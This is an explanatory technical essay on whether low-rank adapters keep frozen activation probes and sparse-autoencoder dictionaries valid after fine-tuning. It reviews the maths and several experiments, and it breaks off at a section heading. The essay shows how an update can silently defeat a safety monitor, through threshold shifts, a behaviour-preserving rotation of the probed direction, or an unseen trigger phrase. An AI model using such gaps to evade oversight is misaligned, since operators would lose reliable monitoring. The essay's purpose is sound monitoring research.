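# Do low-rank adapters and other constrained updates keep model inspection valid?

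## What an adapter changes and what inspection tools read

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a language model further while leaving its original weights unchanged. Developers adopted it because it is cheap, and researchers who study the insides of models have since taken an interest in it too. Their tools, which flag or describe what goes on inside a network, depend on the exact weights of the model they were built for, so any later training can make the tools wrong. If later training could only add a small, separate piece to the model, the old tools might keep working, and researchers could examine the new piece by itself. That depends on how the added piece changes the quantities the tools measure.

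### Fine-tuning and the residual stream

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to predict text from a very large dataset. Fine-tuning is any later training, on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, to make the model follow instructions, refuse certain requests or do better at mathematics. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. The weight delta, which is the new weights minus the old ones, is a complete record of these changes.

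Inspection tools mostly take their readings elsewhere. They work on activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular text. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a common place to take those readings is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described as a communication channel between layers. Every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own running vector. Each layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back in, so the vector after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

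h_ℓ = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_ℓ

Here e is the token's original embedding and each o is the output of one layer.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a change to an early layer's output remains in the stream unless a later layer removes it. Each later layer also receives a different input, so its output can change even if its weights do not. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no preferred set of axes, so rotating every matrix that interacts with it in the same way leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. However, a tool fitted to the old axes would return nonsense on the rotated model, and no test of the model's behaviour would reveal the problem.

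### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning of a very large model is expensive, and every customised version needs its own complete set of weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze the original weights and train only an addition to them:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

W is an original weight matrix with d rows and k columns, and it stays fixed during training. B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling constant. The rank, r, is far smaller than d or k. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero at first and the adapted model is identical to the original. The trained matrices B and A are the adapter.

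When a vector x reaches the matrix, A reduces it to r numbers, each of which measures how far x points along one learned direction. B uses those numbers as weights to add up r learned output directions, and the model adds the scaled result to Wx. With r = 16, everything the adapter contributes at that matrix passes through 16 numbers per token. The rank limits how many directions the change can use, but not how large the change can be.

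A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B together hold 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. In the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix at rank 4, which cut the file they had to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Developers also choose which matrices receive an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found, in experiments on Llama and Qwen models, that adapters did much better when they covered the MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately, than when they covered attention alone. A small update today may therefore change every weight matrix in every layer.

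An operator can keep the adapter unmerged, as a separate pair of matrices whose output the model adds on each pass. A server can then hold one copy of the base model and many adapters in memory, and pick an adapter for each request. The operator can instead merge the adapter by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result as an ordinary weight matrix, which adds no time when the model runs. Anyone who kept the adapter can undo the merge by subtracting the same product, which recovers W up to rounding. Somebody who has only the merged weights, without the adapter or the base, cannot. Merging hardly affects the activations, since the arithmetic is the same. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested both forms of the same adapters and found that old probes degraded almost identically on the two.

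### Probes and dictionaries

A linear probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations. To build one, researchers collect texts with known labels, say harmful and harmless requests, run them through the model and save the activation h at some layer. They then fit a vector w, as long as h, and a number b, so that the score

s = w·h + b

comes out high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. In geometric terms w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. An alarm goes off when s exceeds a fixed threshold T.

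Probes began as a research tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how they flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used them to test whether a layer's activations contained grammatical categories or the length of a sentence. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has put such probes into public versions of Gemini. The simplest version averages the score over all the tokens in a prompt. The researchers chose each threshold on a separate validation set by weighing false alarms against misses, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The probes need almost no extra computation because the model already computes the activations.

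A probe answers one question that somebody thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder looks for structure without any labels, by learning a dictionary of feature directions. It has an encoder, which turns the activation h into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

ĥ = Dz + c

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes each column of the matrix D as one dictionary direction. The term c is a constant offset, and the list z is the sparse code. For a sentence from a French contract, z might contain a large value for a feature that responds to French, a smaller value for one that responds to legal language, and a few other nonzero values. Researchers name the features by looking at the texts that activate them most strongly.

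Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the code for using too many features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that this objective rewards only faithful reconstruction and sparsity. Checking whether the features match any real structure inside the model requires separate tests. Whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct ends up in the error, h − ĥ, which no feature label covers.

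Researchers fit both kinds of tool to one set of weights. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) states explicitly that dictionaries are trained on activations from a frozen base model. When the model changes, w, b, T and D stay the same. Duan describes the usual practice as resting on an implicit contract that the representation will not change under routine updates. A frozen probe is one trained on the old model's activations and then applied unchanged to the new model's.

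The activation drift, Δh, is the difference between the new activation and the old one on a given input. It changes the score of a linear probe with weight vector w by exactly w·Δh, so even a large drift does no harm to the probe if it is at right angles to w, while a modest drift along w can do a lot of harm. A tool is stale when drift has made its readings unreliable. The obvious remedy is to refit it, which means training it again on the updated model's activations. Refitting takes labelled data for a probe and a large training run for a dictionary, and it must be repeated after every update.

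### The proposal

The idea that a small update might be enough is older than LoRA. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) used a fixed random projection to spread a short list of trainable numbers over all of a model's weights. They then looked for the shortest list that reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters, 207 numbers were enough to learn to recognise paraphrases from about 3,700 sentence pairs, and a similar task with 363,000 question pairs took 774. Larger models tended to need fewer.

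This led Hu and colleagues to guess that the weight delta of each matrix would also have a low rank. Their results on GPT-3 were consistent with that guess. In translating questions into database queries, the model reached 73.4% accuracy with rank 1 and 73.5% with rank 64.

The earlier finding supports the later one less strongly than it appears to. A random projection spreads its 207 trainable numbers over the whole network, and the resulting change to any one matrix will generally have full rank, so training few numbers does not confine the change to few directions. Hu and colleagues also did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task. Their counterexample was a task in a different language from the one used in pre-training, where retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

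Later evidence on performance is more favourable to the proposal. Few developers would accept a safeguard that made their models noticeably worse, but Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size. It also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1 in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own attempts. LoRA fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity.

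Unlike the work above, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, set out to make models easier to inspect. They wanted to know what changes in a model when it learns to reason at length, but the difference between a fully fine-tuned model and its base is too diffuse to study easily. So they trained a rank-1 adapter on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to keep the difference minimal. At rank 1, each adapted matrix gives a single number per token, for a total of 448 numbers per token in this model, and they treated the adapter itself as a measurement device.

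The strongest argument for confining later training to adapters begins with the base weights, which stay exactly as they were when researchers fitted their tools to them. The change is small and separate from those weights, so an auditor can store and study it on its own. The auditor can also switch the adapter off, run the old and new models on the same input, and compare their activations token by token, knowing that every difference comes from the adapter. Finally, the argument goes, an update with only a few directions cannot rotate the whole residual stream onto new axes, which is the one change that would break every tool at once.

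*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives some indirect support for the idea that old probes still work after a LoRA update. It found that models trained on several tasks in a row lose far less performance on earlier tasks with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The main reason appears to be the frozen weights rather than the low rank, though the experiments don't rule out other causes. The support is indirect because the experiments measured task performance, not how well old probes work on the updated models.

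The case is also slightly overstated. Anyone who kept a copy of the original weights can compare old and new activations even after full fine-tuning; an adapter only reduces the resources needed. The base weights stay intact, but the tools read activations, and a frozen layer downstream of an adapter receives inputs that it never received before. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, note that an adapter's influence on activations is low-rank before the nonlinear functions act on them. A transformer applies such functions in every layer, so the influence may not stay low-rank.

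### Three meanings of "valid"

A developer who updates a model and reports that the old probe is still valid might mean that it still ranks cases correctly. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

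Even on a model that nobody has updated, a probe that ranks examples well is not necessarily a working detector. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), a probe scored vulnerable code above its repaired version in 61 to 67% of pairs, on types of weakness absent from its training data. The researchers consider this a usable ranking signal, but say the main step left before deployment is to turn it into a calibrated detector with an absolute threshold.

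The developer might instead mean that the alarm still behaves as it did. This is a claim about the probe's operating point, which is its false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that set it off) and true-positive rate (the share of harmful cases it catches) at its fixed threshold. An update can make these rates much worse without changing how the probe ranks cases.

A simple example shows how. Let the scores of harmless requests follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of T = 2.33 then gives false alarms on 1% of them. Let harmful requests have the same spread around a mean of 3. Now an update adds the same vector to every activation, and that vector happens to raise every score by 1.3. Every case keeps its place in the order, so AUROC cannot change. But a harmless request now sets off the alarm if its old score was above 1.03, and about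 15% of them qualify. A service with a million harmless requests a day would go from 10,000 false alarms to about 150,000. A shift of the same size downwards is quieter and probably worse:

| Change in every score | AUROC | False alarms at T = 2.33 | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| +1.3 | 0.98 | 15% | 98% |
| −1.3 | 0.98 | 0.01% | 26% |

With the upward shift, moving the threshold to 3.63 restores the original rates exactly, and finding that number requires only scoring a sample of harmless requests on the updated model. However, somebody has to know that the shift occurred, and some common statistics will not reveal it. Duan, for instance, reports the change in AUROC and the recall (true-positive rate) at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. Recall at these fixed rates is more informative about the region where alarms operate. But holding the false-positive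 rate at 1% means resetting the threshold to whatever value now gives that rate, so in this example the recall would stay at 75%. The damage would show up only in a test that keeps the old threshold.

The third possible claim is that the tool still covers everything in the model that matters, including what the update added. AUROC and the operating point don't measure this if the test cases predate the update. A probe for harmful requests can pass all its old tests on a model that has since learned to respond to a secret trigger phrase, because no test case contains the phrase.

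Coverage matters more for dictionaries, because part of their appeal is completeness. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) mentions the ambition of listing all of a model's features to guarantee that it will not do dangerous things such as deceive. A list that was complete for the base model may not be complete for the adapted model. If an adapter writes along a direction that the dictionary never had to represent, the encoder can spread that direction over several unrelated features or leave it in the reconstruction error. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports reconstruction failures of this kind and warns that an auditor who relies on a dictionary trained on the base model may miss what the adapter contributes. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that, even without an update, an inactive feature does not prove that the corresponding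 information is absent, because the dictionary may have distributed it among other features.

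## What a limit on rank guarantees mathematically

An adapter's rank limits how many directions it can use to change a matrix's output. For a single matrix, we can work out exactly what this limit protects. The protection is narrow, and most of it disappears once the changed output passes through later layers.

### One adapted matrix

Suppose a vector x reaches a matrix whose weight delta is ΔW = (α/r)BA. The output then shifts by

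ΔWx = (α/r)B(Ax)

For any input x, the adapter shifts the layer's output by BAx. This shift is a mixture of the r columns of B, so it always lies in B's column space. If x is at right angles to every row of A, Ax is zero and the output does not change. With rank 16 and 4096-dimensional inputs, the unaffected inputs form a 4080-dimensional space.

Both guarantees always hold, but neither limits the size of the shift. Multiplying B by 1000 doesn't change the rank and makes every shift 1000 times larger.

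The size depends on the singular values of the delta. One can write any matrix of rank r as a sum of r simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece takes the part of the input that lies along the direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and outputs the result along the direction u. The largest singular value, σ₁, is the spectral norm. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, argue that it is the right measure of the size of a weight update, because it is the most by which the matrix can stretch any vector:

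|ΔWx| ≤ σ₁|x|

An input that points along v₁ reaches this limit. The more familiar Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. It measures the total change in a matrix, however widely that change is spread.

An example shows how far apart the two can be. Let x have length 100, and compare a rank-1 delta with a full-rank one:

| | Rank-1 delta | Full-rank delta |
|---|---|---|
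| Singular values | one, of 0.05 | 4096, all of 0.005 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Largest possible shift | 5 | 0.5 |
| Typical shift for an input in a random direction | 0.08 | 0.5 |

The full-rank delta has a Frobenius norm more than six times as large as the rank-1 delta's, yet it cannot move any input by more than 0.5. The rank-1 delta can move an input ten times as far, but only if the input lines up with its one input direction. It hardly affects an input that points in a random direction.

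The relative importance of the last two rows depends on how closely inputs align with the delta, and training tends to align them. Yang and colleagues show that one step of gradient descent on one example produces a rank-1 delta whose input direction is that example's activation. The delta therefore has the largest effect on that example that its spectral norm allows. For text similar to the fine-tuning data, the worst case is a reasonable guide to the normal case.

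An adapter should change a model less on inputs unlike its fine-tuning data, and there is some evidence of this from image generators. *LoRAtorio* (Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki, 2025) found that a model with an adapter stayed closer to the base model when the prompt lay outside the adapter's training domain, and attributed this to the low-rank structure. This pattern may be weaker in language models. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) found that trained adapters in Qwen 3 0.6B overlapped with the strongest input direction of the original value matrices more than random ones would, and that the overlap grew during training at ranks 8 and 32. An adapter that responds to a direction the whole model relies on will also affect text unrelated to its task.

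A lower rank does not lead to a smaller delta in practice either. For a GPT-3 query matrix with a Frobenius norm of 61.95, Hu and colleagues measured a delta with a Frobenius norm of 6.91 at rank 4 and 3.57 at rank 64. The delta's spectral norm was therefore at least 3.46 at rank 4 and at most 3.57 at rank 64. So cutting the rank by a factor of 16 reduced the largest possible shift only slightly, if at all, and may well have increased it.

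### How much of the shift reaches a probe

The change in a probe's score depends on the angle θ between its weight vector w and the shift:

w·Δh = |w||Δh| cos θ

If the shift had nothing to do with the probe, its direction would be random relative to w. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles. The squared cosine between them averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, and the cosine itself is close to normally distributed around zero. Its average absolute size is therefore

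mean |cos θ| ≈ √(2/(πd))

For d = 4096 this is about 0.0125, so a shift of length 5 would change the score of a probe with |w| = 1 by about 0.06.

Whether that matters depends on the probe's margin, which is how far typical scores lie from the threshold. In the earlier example, scores on harmless requests had a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold gave 1% false alarms. If an update raises every score by 0.06, the false alarm rate rises to about 1.2%, which few operators would notice. If the same shift of length 5 points along w, over 99% of harmless requests set off the alarm. The full-rank delta in the example can raise a score by at most 0.5, which would bring the false alarm rate to at most 3.4%.

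Between these extremes, a cosine of 0.26 turns a shift of 5 into the score change of 1.3 that raised false alarms to 15% in that example. This cosine is about 21 times the chance level, but it still means an angle of 75 degrees, which most people would call nearly perpendicular. The chance level is only a baseline, and the real angles have to be measured, because an update that trains a model to refuse harmful requests might well write along directions that a probe for harmful requests uses.

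Even adapters with random directions together cover more of the space than their individual ranks suggest, because a model has many adapters. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4096 dimensions, and two matrices per layer write to the stream. Rank-16 adapters on all of these matrices can write in 32 × 2 × 16 = 1024 directions, a quarter of the total. The projection of a random w onto the space they span would be about half as long as w. At rank 64, the adapters together could reach every direction in the stream.

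A rank limit does not settle which kind of validity fails, either. For a rank-1 delta that writes directly to the stream where the probe reads, the change in score is

σ₁(w·u₁)(v₁·x)

Only the last factor depends on the input. If it is about the same for all requests, only the operating point gets worse. If it is larger for harmless requests than for harmful ones, their ranking can change too.

A low-rank update can rotate the one direction a probe depends on, even though rotating every axis of the residual stream would take a delta of nearly full rank in each matrix. Suppose we rotate the stream by 90 degrees in the plane that contains the probe's direction w and some unrelated direction z, and leave everything else in place. If R is this rotation, each matrix W that writes to the stream must become RW. The delta is (R − I)W, where I is the identity matrix, and its rank is at most 2 because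 R − I is zero outside the plane. Each matrix that reads from the stream needs a matching delta, also of rank at most 2.

With such adapters on every matrix, including the embeddings, the model's outputs would stay exactly the same, but the old probe would now measure z. The normalisation steps in Llama and Qwen models do not prevent this. Nothing obvious would lead ordinary training to this solution, but its existence shows that a rank limit cannot guarantee that a probe still works, even when the model's behaviour matches perfectly.

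### Why the guarantee weakens with depth

So far the shift has gone straight from the adapted matrix to the probe. In a real model, it usually passes through several other layers first. Yang and colleagues start from a network of plain matrices, in which the activation at layer ℓ is the matrix W_ℓ times the activation before it. The drift then follows a simple rule:

Δh_ℓ = ΔW_ℓ h_{ℓ−1} + W_ℓ Δh_{ℓ−1} + ΔW_ℓ Δh_{ℓ−1}

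The first term is the new shift from this layer's adapter, and it stays in the column space of B. The second is drift from earlier layers, which the original weights turn in new directions, possibly towards w, even if every adapter's output is orthogonal to w. The third is this adapter's effect on that drift.

Matrices alone cannot increase the number of dimensions that a shift occupies, but the nonlinear steps between them can. Balzano and colleagues therefore restrict their claim about low-rank influence to activations before such a step. For example, suppose an adapter adds the same vector, (1, 1, 1), to the inputs of three neurons, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. On one text the original inputs are (2, −3, −3). Only the first neuron is active, so the output shifts by (1, 0, 0). On a second text with inputs (−3, 2, −3) it shifts by (0, 1, 0), and on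 a third with (−3, −3, 2) by (0, 0, 1). The input shift lies in one dimension, but the output shifts span three. An MLP layer with thousands of neurons has far more combinations of active and inactive neurons.

Attention has a similar effect. An adapter on a query or key matrix changes how much information each token receives from the others. The new mix shifts the residual stream in a direction that depends on the text rather than on the columns of B.

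One could ignore the drift's direction and bound only its length. The usual method is to find the largest factor by which each layer can magnify a disturbance, then multiply these factors together. If every layer can increase its size by 10%, the bound after 32 layers is about 21 times the original disturbance, and if every layer can double it, the bound is about 4 billion times.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) show how loose such products become in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They trained transformers with 145 million parameters while controlling the norms of the weights, and they had to modify the attention mechanism because standard self-attention has no finite bound that holds for all inputs. A model with a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, against 39% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of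 10²⁶⁴, yet the largest activation value in that model over a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. A bound this loose is correct but doesn't help somebody who needs to know whether a score has moved by 1.3.

Koubbi and colleagues studied the role of depth in a simplified transformer that has no MLP and uses the same single attention head in every layer. Their general bound on drift is proportional to the size of the weight change but grows doubly exponentially with depth. They also proved that a small enough change to the value matrix keeps the tokens near their original positions up to a certain depth. Under further assumptions, even a very small change makes the tokens move away from those positions at a greater depth. A probe in an early layer might therefore remain accurate when one in a later layer has failed.

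Their measurements on Qwen 3 0.6B are consistent with this. They ran 512 held-out samples through the base model and through adapted models with ranks from 8 to 512, and recorded the first layer at which the activations differed by more than 20%. Early in training this was around layer 28, the model's last, and by the end it was around layer 16. These results cover only one small model, and they measure the size of the drift but not its angle to any probe.

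They also added random matrices of various ranks to the same model. The damage to its predictions depended on the Frobenius norm of the added matrix, not on its rank. This fits the example above, because random deltas do not line up with the inputs, so their typical effect depends on the total amount of change. Rank did matter for trained adapters, so random deltas are a poor substitute for real ones in such tests.

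### Intruder dimensions

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that low rank itself does harm. It compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. After full fine-tuning, the vectors with the largest singular values closely matched those of the original matrix, but after LoRA some of them matched no original vector. The paper calls these intruder dimensions, defined as singular vectors of the updated matrix whose cosine similarity to every original singular vector is below a chosen cutoff.

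An intruder dimension is a combination of the original singular vectors, which already span the whole space. Its cosine with each of them can still be small, since a vector that mixes 4096 of them equally has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. The updated matrix strongly amplifies this combination, which the original matrix did not particularly amplify. The GPT-3 measurements of Hu and colleagues are consistent with this. The rank-4 delta had a norm of 6.91, while the original query matrix had a norm of only 0.32 along the delta's directions.

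Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, but none at rank 2048 in a model trained on mathematics. These dimensions also seem to cause some of the forgetting that comes with fine-tuning. In a rank-256 model trained on mathematics, scaling the strongest intruder in each matrix down to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Scaling down original singular vectors of similar strength made forgetting worse.

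LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most of Shuttleworth and colleagues' single-task experiments. But when they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, intruder dimensions built up and LoRA forgot more. This conflicts with the 2026 experiments on sequential fine-tuning, in which LoRA preserved earlier tasks far better, possibly because Shuttleworth and colleagues merged each adapter into the model before training the next, so the original weights changed.

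Later work has confirmed that intruder dimensions exist and partly explained them. *VeFA* (2025), which proposes an alternative to LoRA, found them in most layers of RoBERTa-Large across several language tasks. It also found that the number of intruders in a layer does not reliably indicate how strong they are.

In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) use the singular values of the original matrix to calculate a critical strength for each layer. An intruder should appear once the largest singular value of the delta exceeds it. Across 18 adapters and 9840 scans of individual layers, the prediction was within a factor of two of the observed threshold 82% of the time. Assigning every layer its adapter's median threshold does equally well, so that figure alone is not impressive. More convincingly, the calculation distinguished layers with intruders from those without at an average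 AUROC of 0.89, and it requires no training run to set the threshold.

On this account, intruders appear when an update concentrates its strength in a few directions, and low rank matters because it encourages this. Full fine-tuning on the same data spread the update over roughly 345 to 385 directions, the strongest of which was 100 to 200 times too weak to produce an intruder. A rank limit does not always produce intruders. At rank 256, the share of matrices with intruders ranged from none in OLMo-2 to 91% in Mistral, and halving the learning rate cut Mistral's share to 27%.

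Xie and Alanwar also report a negative result that matters more for guarantees. Classical theory bounds how far the main directions of a matrix can turn if the delta is small compared with the gaps between the matrix's singular values. None of the 9840 scans met this condition, because the gaps in real language models are too narrow. Koubbi and colleagues' theorem limits drift at any depth in their simplified transformer, but it also requires a gap larger than the disturbance, so it may be equally hard to apply.

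None of this work tested probes or dictionaries. A strong new output direction could plausibly cause problems for both, but forgetting is a loss of performance, which can happen without any probe becoming stale.

### Limits on a change in behaviour

Developers often constrain a model's outputs instead of its weights. They commonly measure the change in outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions diverge. A very small KL divergence between an updated model and the old one does not guarantee that little has changed inside.

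Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have similar output distributions but dissimilar representations. They consider models that compute a final vector for the text, compare it with a stored vector for each token, and turn the results into probabilities. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough to span the space, their final vectors must be related by an invertible linear transformation. So even exact agreement allows the kind of rotation that breaks a frozen probe, though refitting the probe would fix it.

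If the models' output probabilities match only approximately, even the linear relationship can fail. The proof makes a second model by shuffling the first model's token vectors. Each text's final vector moves with the token vector it matches best, so the same token stays most probable in both models. As the token vectors get longer, that token's probability approaches 1 in both models, and the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero. The final vectors don't change as this happens, and no linear transformation relates one model's to the other's.

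Nielsen and colleagues also found very different representations in separately trained image classifiers with similar accuracy. An adapted model starts from the base model's weights, so its representations are much less likely to differ that much from the base model's. The theorem shows that a KL limit doesn't guarantee similar representations, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises. The researchers also define a stricter distance, based on how log-probabilities vary across inputs and outputs, for which closeness does imply similar representations. This similarity is again only up to a linear transformation, so an old probe may still need refitting.

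### Which constraint guarantees what

The constraints on offer protect different things:

| Constraint | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of at most r | Each matrix's direct shift stays within r directions and is zero for inputs at right angles to the rows of A | The size of the shift, its angle to a probe, and its form after later nonlinear steps |
| Spectral norm of at most s | Each matrix's direct shift is at most s times the length of its input | The angle to a probe; bounds over many layers are usually too loose to use |
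| Columns of B at right angles to w | The adapter adds nothing directly to that probe's score | Drift that later layers turn towards w, and all other probes |
| Small output KL divergence | Similar next-token predictions, on average, for the kind of text tested | The activations, and behaviour on other text |

Of these, a norm limit comes closest to protecting an alarm threshold. If a single adapted matrix writes to the stream just before the probe, a score can change by at most |w| × s × |x|. Any case whose score is further than that from the threshold will stay on the same side of it.

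Keeping the update at right angles to w is more precise and restricts it very little, since each probe rules out only one direction in 4096. For a single matrix directly before the probe, this preserves the score exactly. With adapters in many layers, the total drift must be at right angles to w. A training method can encourage this on sample texts but cannot guarantee it for every input.

Adapting only the layers after the one a probe reads guarantees that the probe's input on a given text is unchanged, whatever the update's rank or size. However, nothing the update added is visible at the layer the probe reads. Orthogonality has a milder version of this problem, because a probe cannot detect a change that adds nothing to its score. Both constraints can preserve a probe's ranking and threshold, but they do not extend its coverage to what the model has newly learned.

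## Experiments that freeze a probe and then train an adapter

Limiting an adapter's rank does not control the angle between the change it makes to activations and a probe's weight vector, so only experiments can show how often adapters break probes in practice. In the basic experiment, researchers fit a probe to a model's activations and freeze it, train an adapter on the model, and then use the frozen probe to rescore the same held-out texts.

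Duan ran many variations of this test, and the results count against the proposal. After LoRA training, 43% of the frozen probes were much worse at ranking cases. However, the information the probes relied on was usually still in the activations, and Duan could recover it without new labels.

### How the tests worked

The models were Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two open chat models with roughly 2 and 7 billion parameters. The probes, which Duan calls monitors, covered four topics. The harmfulness probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the privacy probe separates texts that contain personal information from texts that don't. The high-stakes probe separates serious situations from trivial ones in synthetic texts built from matching templates. The refusal-compliance probe separates unsafe prompts from safe prompts that resemble them. Despite its name, it does not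 predict whether the model will refuse.

Each topic had up to 1,000 labelled examples, with 70% for training and the rest for testing. For every model and topic, Duan trained five linear probes at each of six layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24), using a different random sample of the training examples for each of the five. Every probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt.

Duan then applied twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. Three were rank-16 adapters, trained separately on general instructions, on refusing harmful requests, and on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more were the same adapters after being merged into the model's weights. The last was QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a base model whose frozen weights are quantized to 4 bits. Three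 of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations of model, topic, layer, update and probe, which Duan calls cells.

Duan fixed two criteria for a stale probe before the full run. A big drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and an operational failure is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update. Probes also had to have an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the original model to be included, and all of them did. Both criteria measure only ranking, so they can't detect an alarm threshold that has stopped working while the ranking stays intact.

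### Fine-tuning does far more damage than quantization

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all five forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on type | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, unmerged | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

This contrast held when Duan varied the cutoff for a big drop between 0.03 and 0.07. The rate of big drops stayed below 7% for quantization and above 35% for every type of LoRA update.

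The contrast is also evidence against the idea that low rank protects a probe. Quantization rounds nearly every weight, so its weight delta generally has full rank, yet it hardly affected the probes. The adapters were confined to 16 directions per matrix but did much more harm. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. The mathematics suggests a similar explanation, since rounding errors are small and unlikely to line up with the inputs or with a probe, while training concentrates an adapter's effect on the inputs it learns from.

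In all but three of 720 matched pairs, the merged and unmerged versions of the same adapter either both produced a large drop or both did not. The harm to the probes must therefore come from the weight change itself, not from how a server applies it.

These results are less certain than the number of cells suggests. The 720 unmerged LoRA cells come from six trained adapters, three for each model, and the QLoRA cells come from two. Cells that share an adapter are not independent, so Duan's confidence interval for LoRA's rate of big drops, 40 to 47%, is probably too narrow. Duan also trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024. That rules out a single unusual adapter as the explanation, but 0.024 is about two-thirds of a typical loss of 0.037.

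Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the refusal-compliance texts and the same six layers. They trained rank-16 adapters for only 32 or 64 steps, with eight examples per step, on 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught the model to answer harmful requests with a short stock refusal. Ordinary frozen probes still lost between 5 and 10 points of AUROC on average, where a point is 0.01. Doubling the number of examples did not consistently increase this drop, and with plain LoRA the drop became smaller on both models.

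Bakker and Louizos's results cast doubt on Duan's conclusion that QLoRA is especially damaging. Duan's QLoRA adapters were trained only on safety data, while the LoRA figure averages over three kinds of data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the adapter type from that of the training data. Bakker and Louizos trained both types on the same examples. QLoRA did about as much damage as LoRA on the 3B model. On the 7B model, it did less damage than LoRA with 256 examples and slightly more with 512.

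The two studies disagree about how fragile the refusal-compliance probe is. It was the most stable of Duan's four probes, with a median loss of about half a point. Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of average: a few layers where the probe collapses barely affect a median, whereas Bakker and Louizos average over all six layers, so one bad layer can lower the result. The training data also differed. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured a median loss of about 0.9 points for harmful-prompt probes over nine rank-16 adapters on a Mistral model. That is well below the losses Bakker and Louizos found and Duan's median of 3.7 points across all LoRA cells, and Shire and Kim call the difference unexplained. Small adapters can clearly make probes stale, but there is no reliable figure for how often they do.

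### Some probes are much more fragile than others

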